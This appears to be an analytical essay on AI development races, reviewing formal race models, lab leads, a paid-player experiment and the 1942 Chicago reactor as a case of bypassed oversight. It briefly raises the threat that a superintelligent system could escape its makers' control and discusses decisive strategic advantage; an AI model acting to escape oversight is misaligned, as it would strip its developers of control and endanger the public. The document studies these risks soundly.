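# Who should build advanced AI first: universities, single research groups, and the race to be first

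## The question and the background it needs

Several companies, most of them American, are trying to build artificial intelligence that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. People have long disputed whether anyone should build it, and how fast. A narrower dispute is about who should build it first. A university, or a single research group with nothing to sell, looks like an attractive candidate because neither has shareholders waiting for a product. But a group that seems cautious on its own may lose its caution once it sees a rival close behind. So the question is also how wanting to be first affects how careful a builder is.

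In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that trying to build advanced AI first risks a race to the bottom on safety practices and the rules that govern them. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter, Grey and Segerie (2025) count races among the conditions that amplify every other danger from AI, because racing developers feel pressure to deploy systems before testing them adequately. Both arguments concern incentives, and evidence from real competitors is needed to establish how far they have behaved this way.

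The first half of the question assumes that who builds advanced AI changes the outcome. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, believes it does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster and holds that the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. He also concedes that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' practices but speeds up the whole field by being ahead, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants a careful group to lead. Rendall and colleagues give a reason to doubt the assumption that the builder matters. A system far more intelligent than people might escape its makers' control, and then it would not matter much who made it.

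### Terms

Advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Human-level AI is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which Rendall and colleagues define as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than that. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the best public ones of November 2026, real tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, though a few writers maintain that AGI has already arrived.

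A frontier lab is an organisation that trains some of the most capable models of the day. It needs compute, meaning chips, data centres and the electricity to run them. Engineers measure the compute used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic. Most of this compute has traditionally gone into pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns from a very large body of data.

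A lead is the distance between the front-runner and the next competitor, in time or in capability. The usual public measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on at least four standard tests into one score. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be roughly converted into months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. At 14 points a year, that gap is about seven weeks. In the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on average. The same conversion gives a lag of about seven months, but Epoch AI measured four, so the conversion is imprecise.

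A safety precaution is any step that lowers the chance of harm but takes time or money or reduces performance. The definition includes this sacrifice because competition gives nobody a reason to drop a step that doesn't require one. A clear example is Anthropic's decision to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei announced in November 2026 in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment (how well its aims fit those of its makers) and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would want).

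### Four kinds of builder

The candidates differ in who funds them, who governs them, and who can stop a project that its researchers want to continue.

A university gets its money from public grants, gifts, endowment income and student fees. Trustees and senior officers govern it, though by custom its academics choose their own research topics. A funder can end a project by withholding the next grant, and the university's leaders can refuse to give it space and staff. A review committee can also refuse permission for some projects, but these committees mostly deal with human subjects and hazardous biological material, so a large training run might never come before one.

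An independent research group is smaller and has no parent institution. It may be a charity, a private institute or a young firm without products, and a few patrons often pay for all of it. The director decides nearly everything. The patrons can withdraw their money, but apart from the law there may be no other check on the director. Such groups do not always stay small. Anthropic began as a team that had left OpenAI, and in November 2026 it raised $81.3 billion in the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

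That flotation shows the scale at which a company's lab works. Investors and customers pay for the lab. Executives and directors govern it and can most readily stop a project, as Anthropic's management did when it postponed its own training run. According to UA.News, one of Amodei's proposals for federal law would let an outside regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous, but this is not yet law.

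Governments fund a joint public project, and officials or an international council govern it. A legislature can end its country's part by refusing the money, and if several states take part, their treaty determines whether one of them can halt the whole project. Public funding does not by itself make a project shared or slow. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the atomic bomb. Rendall and colleagues quote the commission as recommending a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

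### What being first brings

Builders may want to be first for money, for scientific credit or for lasting power over others, and the three make for different races.

In a commercial race, a company can be second for a while and still make a fortune, and the order can change. Mint's *Anthropic's giant IPO puts the heat on OpenAI* puts OpenAI's 2025 revenue at $13 billion, nearly triple Anthropic's. For 2026, Goldman Sachs, the lead bank on Anthropic's flotation, expected Anthropic's revenue to be $53 billion, while OpenAI expected $35 billion for itself. The two firms book sales through cloud partners differently, so the comparison is inexact. Forecasts of Anthropic's 2030 revenue range from $414 billion to $636 billion, and OpenAI has told investors that it is aiming for $446 billion. But companies have to keep improving, because a lead earns money only while competitors stay behind. *Are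 Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the fear that cheap open-weight models will stay close enough to the best closed ones to turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the frontier labs' margins.

In science, the credit for a discovery, called priority, goes to whoever reports it first. A scientist who reports the same result a month later gets much less, however good the work. But the losing group loses only the credit, because the result is normally public and they can use it immediately. Scientists in such a race have a reason to hurry, and perhaps to keep quiet until they publish, but little reason to fear the winner.

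Fear becomes a motive when the reward for being first is lasting power. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this idea its usual name, a "decisive strategic advantage", which means having technology and other resources so superior that the holder could dominate the world completely. The holder could then prevent anyone else from catching up. Most discussion is about states, but Rendall and colleagues note that some writers extend the argument to non-state actors, which would include a company or a research group.

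The idea rests on the assumption that a small lead can become permanent, which Bostrom thinks depends on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days or weeks, the front-runner will probably finish before anyone else has started, but if this takes decades, several projects will make the transition at the same time. Recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, might make the transition fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and states that AI has not reached that point and will not inevitably reach it.

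The faster AI improves, the larger the capability gap that a given delay produces. Suppose two labs improve at the same rate, one three months behind the other, and capability doubles at regular intervals on some scale. If the doubling time is six months, the leader is always about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If self-improvement cuts the doubling time to one week, the leader is about 8,000 times as capable, because three months contain thirteen doublings. Even then, the lead becomes permanent only if the leader keeps its methods secret and uses those three months to shut the follower out.

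The evidence for such an acceleration is mixed. Progress on Epoch AI's public index has been linear since September 2024. OpenAI's private measure of how well its models predict the next word improved about five times as much in 2026 as in the three years before, according to Parekh (2026) in the technology newsletter *AI*, though OpenAI's chief scientist cautions that the measure does not map directly onto any one task. Academics quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* are unimpressed. Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote of a "hype train", and Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, thought that the growing share of code written by AI shows only that the technology is helpful.

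### How long leads have lasted

The main reason to doubt decisive strategic advantage is that followers have usually caught up within months. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped Epoch AI's index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The gaps between countries are longer. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

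Trailing AI labs keep up partly by using the leader's work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save effort by riding in the leader's slipstream. A lab in second place can train on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), adopt efficiency gains the leader has already proven, read about promising techniques on blogs, or steal from the leader. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting.

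A leader that kept its best model to itself would give its followers less to copy, and Parekh reports that OpenAI already has an internal model ahead of anything it sells. Followers have also caught up quickly only in years when people directed nearly all the research. That record is strong evidence against the claim that any lead tends to grow, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a lead would grow once AI systems did the research themselves. Still, on ChinaTalk's figures, a follower with nothing to copy would be little more than a year late, and a year is decisive only if self-improvement turns out to be very fast. Rendall and colleagues point out that the mere possibility of one party taking over the world could set off an arms race. A mistaken fear of permanent defeat would push competitors to cut precautions just as much as a correct one.

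As of December 2026, companies build the most advanced AI models, and they long ago overtook universities in the number of notable models they produce. Which company leads depends on the measure. According to Parekh, the best public models from OpenAI and Anthropic were tied at about 174 on Epoch's index in late November. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had just overtaken Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's index. But in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly table, Gemini 4 Carbon came first and Fable 5.2 eighth in the overall ranking by users' blind votes. StanislavKrym reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that the American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's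 AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the Chinese lag may be growing towards nine months, as the United States closes loopholes in its chip controls and American labs guard against distillation. Leads are so short that a six-week precaution takes nearly as long as the median model has stayed on top, and Amodei and others are calling for a common slowdown.

Comparing races requires five facts about each one. The first two are who raced and what they would gain by being first, since a group seeking credit and a state afraid of conquest will not hurry in the same way. The third is how close the rival was and how close competitors thought it was, because competitors act on what they believe at the time and sometimes learn only afterwards that nobody was near. The fourth is which precaution changed, and whether someone dropped, shortened, moved or added it. The fifth is who had the power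 to say no, and whether that person or body was also in the race.

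## What formal models and an experiment say about racing teams

### The 2013 race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives a very simple mathematical model of the worry that rivals make a builder less careful. Economists who write about AI races still cite the model.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each team draws a capability c at random, with every value between 0 and μ equally likely. It also chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference, because only the winner's AI gets built.

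The number μ determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. A team that drops every precaution adds 1 to its score, which seldom makes up for a difference in skill when μ is 10. But when μ is 0.5, the least skilful team can overtake the most skilful one by taking enough risk.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. They call e "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

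They then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team gains by changing only its own. Teams could get there gradually, each reducing its safety a little in response to the others. The outcome need not be good for any of them, since all the teams might prefer to be more careful together but none can bring that about alone.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the situation in 2013, when researchers knew their own resources but not how hard AI would be. All teams then face the same decision and choose the same s, so each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount ε:

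- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se. The cut therefore gains it εse/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut only adds danger. This costs it ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, teams choose total safety. Safety (s) therefore falls as the number of teams (n) or their enmity (e) rises, and it rises when skill matters more (a higher μ).

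If each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals', a weak team is unlikely to win, so it loses little by taking risks. Balancing gain against loss as before gives s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, their choices depend on the lead Δ, the gap in capability between the best team and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety more than Δ below the leader's. When the leader's safety is s, overtaking is worth at most s − Δ to the runner-up and staying behind is worth s(1 − e). These are equal at s = Δ/e, so that is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake.

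When μ = 2 and e = 1, two teams with no information choose s = 2/2 = 1, so there is no risk of disaster. Five teams choose s = 2/5, and the risk is 0.60.

With private information, each of two teams chooses safety s = x/2, where x is its random draw between 0 and 2. The higher draw averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 0.33. With five teams, each chooses s = x/5. The highest draw averages 5/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the risk is 0.67.

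With public information, the winner's safety equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaging over all possible leads gives a risk of 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) when μ is at least e. The risk is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 0.42, for two teams and 0.67 for five. The table also shows the results for half as much enmity.

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
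|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.45 |

These formulas apply only when there are at least two teams. With n = 1, the private and public formulas both give a risk of 0.25, which is wrong. A lone team wins whatever it does, so it gains nothing by skimping on safety and chooses total safety.

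In every version, the teams give up safety by cutting precautions, but they finish in the same order as they would have otherwise, and the most capable team wins.

Halving the enmity between five ignorant teams cuts the risk from 0.60 to 0.20. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that "friendly teams make friendly AIs" and suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

The model's stranger result is that the risk is never higher when teams know nothing about capabilities than when they know their own or everyone's. With μ = 10, e = 1 and five teams, the risk is 0 if nobody knows anything, about 0.005 if each team knows its own capability, and 0.22 if everyone knows everything. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and all five are unlikely to be weak, but when capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever another team is close behind,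 even if both are strong. Today's AI labs are closer to the public case because their leads are short and publicly measured.

### What the assumptions do

The model gives every team the same enmity, so it leaves out a case that matters for the choice of builder, in which a careful group with no enmity leads a hostile rival. The public-information argument extends to it easily. With two teams, the leader's safety is its lead, Δ, divided by the runner-up's enmity. The leader's own enmity doesn't matter, because the leader can always beat the runner-up while being safer than it by Δ, so it never does better by giving way. A leader that cares only about a good outcome therefore cuts as many precautions as a hostile one would, unless it can make a binding deal with its rival.

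The model also assumes that a disaster harms all the teams equally, whoever causes it. This makes them more reckless, because holding back doesn't protect a team from its rivals' mistakes. Suppose instead that a disaster ruined only the team that caused it and left the others with a payoff of 0.5. Five ignorant teams with μ = 2 and e = 1 would then choose a safety of 0.6 instead of 0.4. The assumption of equal harm fits a lab losing control of a superintelligence, which hurts everybody, better than it fits a lab leaking customers' data, which mostly hurts the lab and those customers.

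The most important assumption is that each team chooses its safety level once and never revises it. A team therefore can't slow down on the condition that a rival does too, or respond when a rival speeds up. Real labs make such choices every few months and can see some of what their competitors do.

### Two firms that respond to each other

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change how fast their capability grows at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. If that firm goes above it, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever, and the risk stays the same or rises the further above it goes. "Pacing" means moving along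 the threshold at speed g.

A firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as a single number, the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing worth the same. What the firms do depends on how it compares with two cutoffs:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Even if both of them race, the extra growth is worth more than the danger, so no such equilibrium has them pacing forever.
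- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. The danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

One of their examples has α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. With an effective hazard of 0.9, two level firms that start at the threshold would each earn 0.40 by pacing and 0.34 by racing, in units of their starting profits, so both want to pace. But if its rival will never slow down, a leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. That difference of only about 1.5 percent is enough to keep both firms in a race that neither wants.

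This is more encouraging than the 2013 model, because selfish firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. But a single careful builder has less influence than in that model. At intermediate risk, one firm cannot bring about the good equilibrium by slowing down, because that also requires its rival to stop at the threshold.

If capabilities start far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the firms race even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. An agreement to slow down is therefore easier to keep if the firms make it early. Faster safety research also helps, because it lowers both cutoffs.

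Fudenberg and Koh's result on information goes against the one from 2013. If a firm's progress becomes visible and profitable only when it deploys a model, some time after building it, a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. When risk is moderate and the maximum danger is low enough, pacing survives only if this lag is short. They argue that firms could therefore benefit from an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with nearly the same access as a lab employee, who would reveal internal progress early. In the 2013 model, such knowledge can only frighten the leader, because a team that sees a rival cheating can't respond later. When firms can respond, the same knowledge makes cheating less attractive. The newer result is a better guide to labs that deal with each other repeatedly, but it requires a firm that sees cheating to be able and willing to respond.

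The firms in this model also agree about the danger. Real firms disagree about it, and a firm that believes the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff will race regardless of what its rival believes. The model has only two firms, and neither can speed up safety research by spending more on it.

### Adding firms

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays arrival. In their model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms favour speed more, and the resulting AGI is more likely to end in disaster.

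They also find a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that achieves it. The firms race anyway. In an account by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. This reasoning extends the 2013 assumption of shared harm. It is one explanation for why some executives warn that AI might kill everyone while spending billions to build it. According to the same account, it would also explain why such firms ask for regulation, because a rule that binds all of them removes the pressure to keep up.

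More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. Below that number, extra resources can reduce risk because each firm has some left over for precautions. The effect reverses once there are more firms. A limit on compute could therefore increase risk in an industry of two or three labs, though it might reduce risk in a crowded one.

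Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic than Fudenberg and Koh about a single careful competitor. If one firm can credibly commit to going slowly and spending more on safety, its rivals should slow down, since they have less to fear from being second. They also think a cautious public project could sometimes improve the outcome. But these benefits depend on a credible commitment, and a lab's own promise may not be enough if its managers can withdraw it next year.

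### Three labs and a common rule

None of these models shows how much speed or danger competition adds. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to estimate both. Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins when an AI system can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field.

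Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on research into more capable models. Safety research gets 5 percent, and the rest serves customers. Each month that a powerful model is in use brings some danger, and so does training a stronger one whose properties nobody knows. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. If the labs slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they also spend more months at that level.

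Gan compares racing with a common rule, a limit on the research share that binds every lab and that maximises the labs' joint payoff:

| | Research share of compute | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research while compute and safety knowledge continue to grow. Few governments or companies would accept a delay of more than four years, so the row with a 12-month limit may be the more useful comparison. Even that delay prevents more than a third of the catastrophes.

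To find out why labs race, Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. Danger means the sum of the monthly rates of catastrophe over the takeoff period. Under a common rule, labs accept another month if it removes at least 0.25 percentage points of danger, which is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. A racing lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 points. Each lab counts only its own third of the shared danger that its speed creates, which adds 0.5 points to the requirement. The other 7.5 points come from the contest for the commercial prize, which a lab is more likely to win if it arrives earlier.

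Gan then removes each force from the model in turn. If a lottery awarded the prize regardless of who arrived first, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. If each lab first had to count all the danger its own research adds, the probability would fall to 33 percent with the contest still running, and the contest would then account for only 39 percent of the reduction. The order matters because the two forces multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every private advantage of speed, including the prize. The contest's share of the reduction, averaged over both orders, is 65 percent.

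The contest looks so important partly because Gan set its strength so that racing labs would put exactly half their compute into research. He acknowledges that this choice largely fixes the contest's share of the 8.3 points. The resulting strength is moderate. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, and a typical recent lead of seven weeks would improve them by only about 13 percent.

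In this model, open publication removes both reasons to race. If every lab publishes its findings about capability immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead. Each lab's research also advances everyone's models, so each lab bears all of the danger it adds. The labs therefore slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to.

This would favour universities, where researchers normally publish what they find, but only under strict conditions. Gan notes that a delay before publication brings back part of the contest, that private research gives labs a reason to speed up again, and that foreign rivals can read published findings too. His model also covers only failures or loss of control at a lab, so it leaves out what criminals might do with the published findings.

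Gan is less hopeful than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues about restraint by one lab. If one of the three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. This lowers the probability of catastrophe to 57 percent, achieving about a quarter of the reduction that the common rule would. When one of N labs slows slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a lab is worth without it, and they speed up if it is worth less. That threshold is 0 for two labs, 3 for three and 8 for four. A careful lab with one competitor can therefore expect some restraint in return, but with many competitors its restraint may lead the others to speed up.

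Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six companies signed in September 2026. He concludes that it will not slow the race, because each lab remains free to choose its speed and gains as much as before from going faster. Audits might still lead labs to devote more compute to safety. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 53.6 percent, though the labs would undo part of the improvement by raising their research share to 75 percent. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. Gan does not model how well the audits work, so he leaves open whether the Accord might catch a dangerous model.

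The inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed many of the other values. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the contest accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average. If the probability is below about 12 percent, discounting and the shared hazard are enough to push labs past a research share of 50 percent, even with no prize for being first. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, although those estimates do not assume a takeoff at full speed.

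The benefit of delay also depends on the assumption that safety knowledge accumulates. In the model, half of the normal rate of learning needs no dedicated compute. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, delay would only lengthen their exposure, and even a common rule would not slow them down. Anyone who doubts that an extra year would produce useful safety research should also doubt Gan's main result.

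### An experiment with paid players

All of these models assume that competitors calculate their interests correctly. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs to play a race for money. Each player represented a company developing a technology.

In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more money right away. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone further won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 percent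 depending on the group.

Even at 90 percent, a player could gain by choosing Unsafe occasionally. Two players who always chose Safe would tie and get £1 each. If one of them chose Unsafe in one of the nine rounds, that player would win the whole £2, with a 10 percent chance of losing it. The risk became severe only for players who chose Unsafe often, which they might do if their opponent did the same.

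Fernández Domingos and Han registered their two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90 percent rather than 60 percent, but players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. They also expected a player's taste for risk, measured by a separate choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe choices, but it did not.

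They added the 10 percent group later, after noticing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in the 10 percent group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The difference is statistically significant in a direct comparison but not in the regressions that control for other factors. The groups also differed in nationality. About 69 percent of the players in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group. A large change in risk may have made people somewhat more careful, but the evidence is weak.

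The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just done so, in a regression that includes both players' previous moves and their positions in the race. This fits tit for tat, but it could also arise because some pairs were more reckless than others. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance a type of analysis that allows for differences between pairs. In that analysis, the effect is much smaller and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

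The evidence on falling behind is weaker still. In the most detailed regression, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only if both players had chosen Safe in the round before. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the researchers leave out each player's first move (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. The paper's title is therefore too strong. The results are better evidence that people match a reckless opponent than that losing makes people reckless.

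Fernández Domingos and Han also built a small evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread. At a maximum risk of 10 percent, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At 60 percent, the best strategy is to open with Unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90 percent it is to open with Safe and then copy. But the model had to include a great deal of random behaviour to best fit the real players. The regressions likewise explain only a small part of the variation in people's choices.

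The experiment is weak evidence of how large such effects would be in a laboratory with thousands of employees. Its players competed for a £2 prize and risked only their own winnings. Every player had a rival, so we cannot tell from the results whether the same people would have been more careful alone. Each player also saw what the opponent had just done and how much risk the opponent had accumulated. AI labs see a competitor's product when it is released, but they may never learn which tests the competitor skipped.

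The tit-for-tat finding is the one most likely to apply to institutions, because managers can also copy a rival's shortcuts, with the added excuse that everyone else is taking them. Historical evidence is needed to show whether they do. Each player in the experiment decided alone in under two minutes, whereas most institutions have people who can refuse, some of whom may not care about being first.

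## The first nuclear reactor, built at the University of Chicago in 1942

In the autumn of 1942, the physicist Arthur Compton had the world's first nuclear reactor built on the University of Chicago campus without telling the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins, who was the person best placed to refuse. Compton expected Hutchins to say no, and he feared that Germany would then have a reactor first, and after that an atomic bomb.

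### How the work came to Chicago

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms. Physicists use k for the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. At exactly 1, it sustains itself and the reactor is "critical". The Americans wanted a reactor mainly because it turns some of its uranium into plutonium, which they hoped to use in a bomb.

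The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had discovered in Berlin in 1938 that uranium atoms could be split, so American scientists had reason to think they were starting behind Germany. According to a history by Argonne National Laboratory, Germany's leadership in neutron research was on everyone's mind. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Eugene Wigner persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter urging President Roosevelt to fund nuclear research before the Nazis developed a bomb. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* describes how the physicist Alvin Graves came to work on his day off because he couldn't sleep, thinking that the Nazis were pushing ahead.

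The research began in universities because the nuclear physicists worked there. In December 1941 the government put Arthur Compton, a Nobel laureate and dean at Chicago, in charge of research on chain reactions. He moved the groups from Columbia and Princeton to Chicago, partly because he could count on its administration's support. Enrico Fermi led the experiments. By September 1942 the Army had taken over the bomb programme, soon known as the Manhattan Project, under General Leslie Groves. The university provided the laboratory, but the federal government paid for the work and was its only customer.

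### From Argonne to Stagg Field

Compton had planned to build the reactor in the Argonne Forest, a preserve about 25 miles southwest of Chicago. By late October the construction workers there were on strike, and the site would not be ready until the end of the year, but the graphite for the reactor was arriving sooner than expected. Fermi told Compton he could run the experiment safely in a squash court under the stands of Stagg Field, a disused football stadium on the campus. Compton, who had predicted a chain reaction by 1 January 1943, told him to go ahead.

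In his memoir, which UChicago News quotes, Compton admitted that the rules required him to take the matter to Hutchins. He explained that he did not because Hutchins, a lawyer, could not judge the hazards, and because if Hutchins thought of the university's welfare, "the only answer he could have given would have been—no". Compton believed that this answer would have been wrong, so he took the responsibility himself.

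The first reason is weak because it would excuse bypassing almost any non-specialist with authority over a technical project. The second is better, because a university president has a duty to the university, and the danger of a German bomb was a matter for the government. But Compton did not ask the government first either. The U.S. Department of Energy (2010), in its official history of the Manhattan Project, writes that Compton decided without informing Groves or the committee of scientists that oversaw the research. Groves (1962), in *Now It Can Be Told*, recalled that he went over the plan with Compton and had "serious misgivings" but did not interfere. Both accounts can be true if Groves heard of the plan in mid-November, after Compton had decided but before the crews had finished building.

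Groves and a group of scientists, including Ernest Lawrence and Robert Oppenheimer, then took several days to satisfy themselves that the experiment posed little danger. Groves could have stopped it, so this was a real check. But he was responsible for getting a bomb quickly, and Lawrence and Oppenheimer both had their own work in the project. Hutchins was the only person with a veto who wasn't responsible for winning the race. The people who lived around Stagg Field had no veto and didn't know about the experiment.

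### The precautions in the squash court

The reactor, Chicago Pile-1, was a literal pile of graphite bricks in 57 layers, many with uranium inside. Graphite slows neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split uranium. The U.S. Department of Energy's *CP-1 Goes Critical* notes that the pile had no radiation shielding and no cooling system. Its safety depended on cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and on how slowly Fermi removed it.

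Cadmium rods ran into the pile from the side. One set would slide in automatically if the reaction passed a chosen level. Another rod, called Zip, hung on a rope tied to the balcony, where Norman Hilberry stood with an axe to cut the rope. The physicist George Weil moved the last rod by hand. Three men on a platform above were ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution if all the rods jammed.

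The builders had also learned a good deal before the test. They had already built thirty smaller piles, none big enough to go critical, according to *The First Atomic File* (Allardice and Trapnell, 1949), an account based on interviews with participants. As the crews stacked the large pile, they measured the neutrons inside it and found that it would go critical at a smaller size than planned. They placed the last layer on the evening of 1 December. Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, who led the two crews, could probably have started the reaction that night, but they locked the rods and waited for Fermi.

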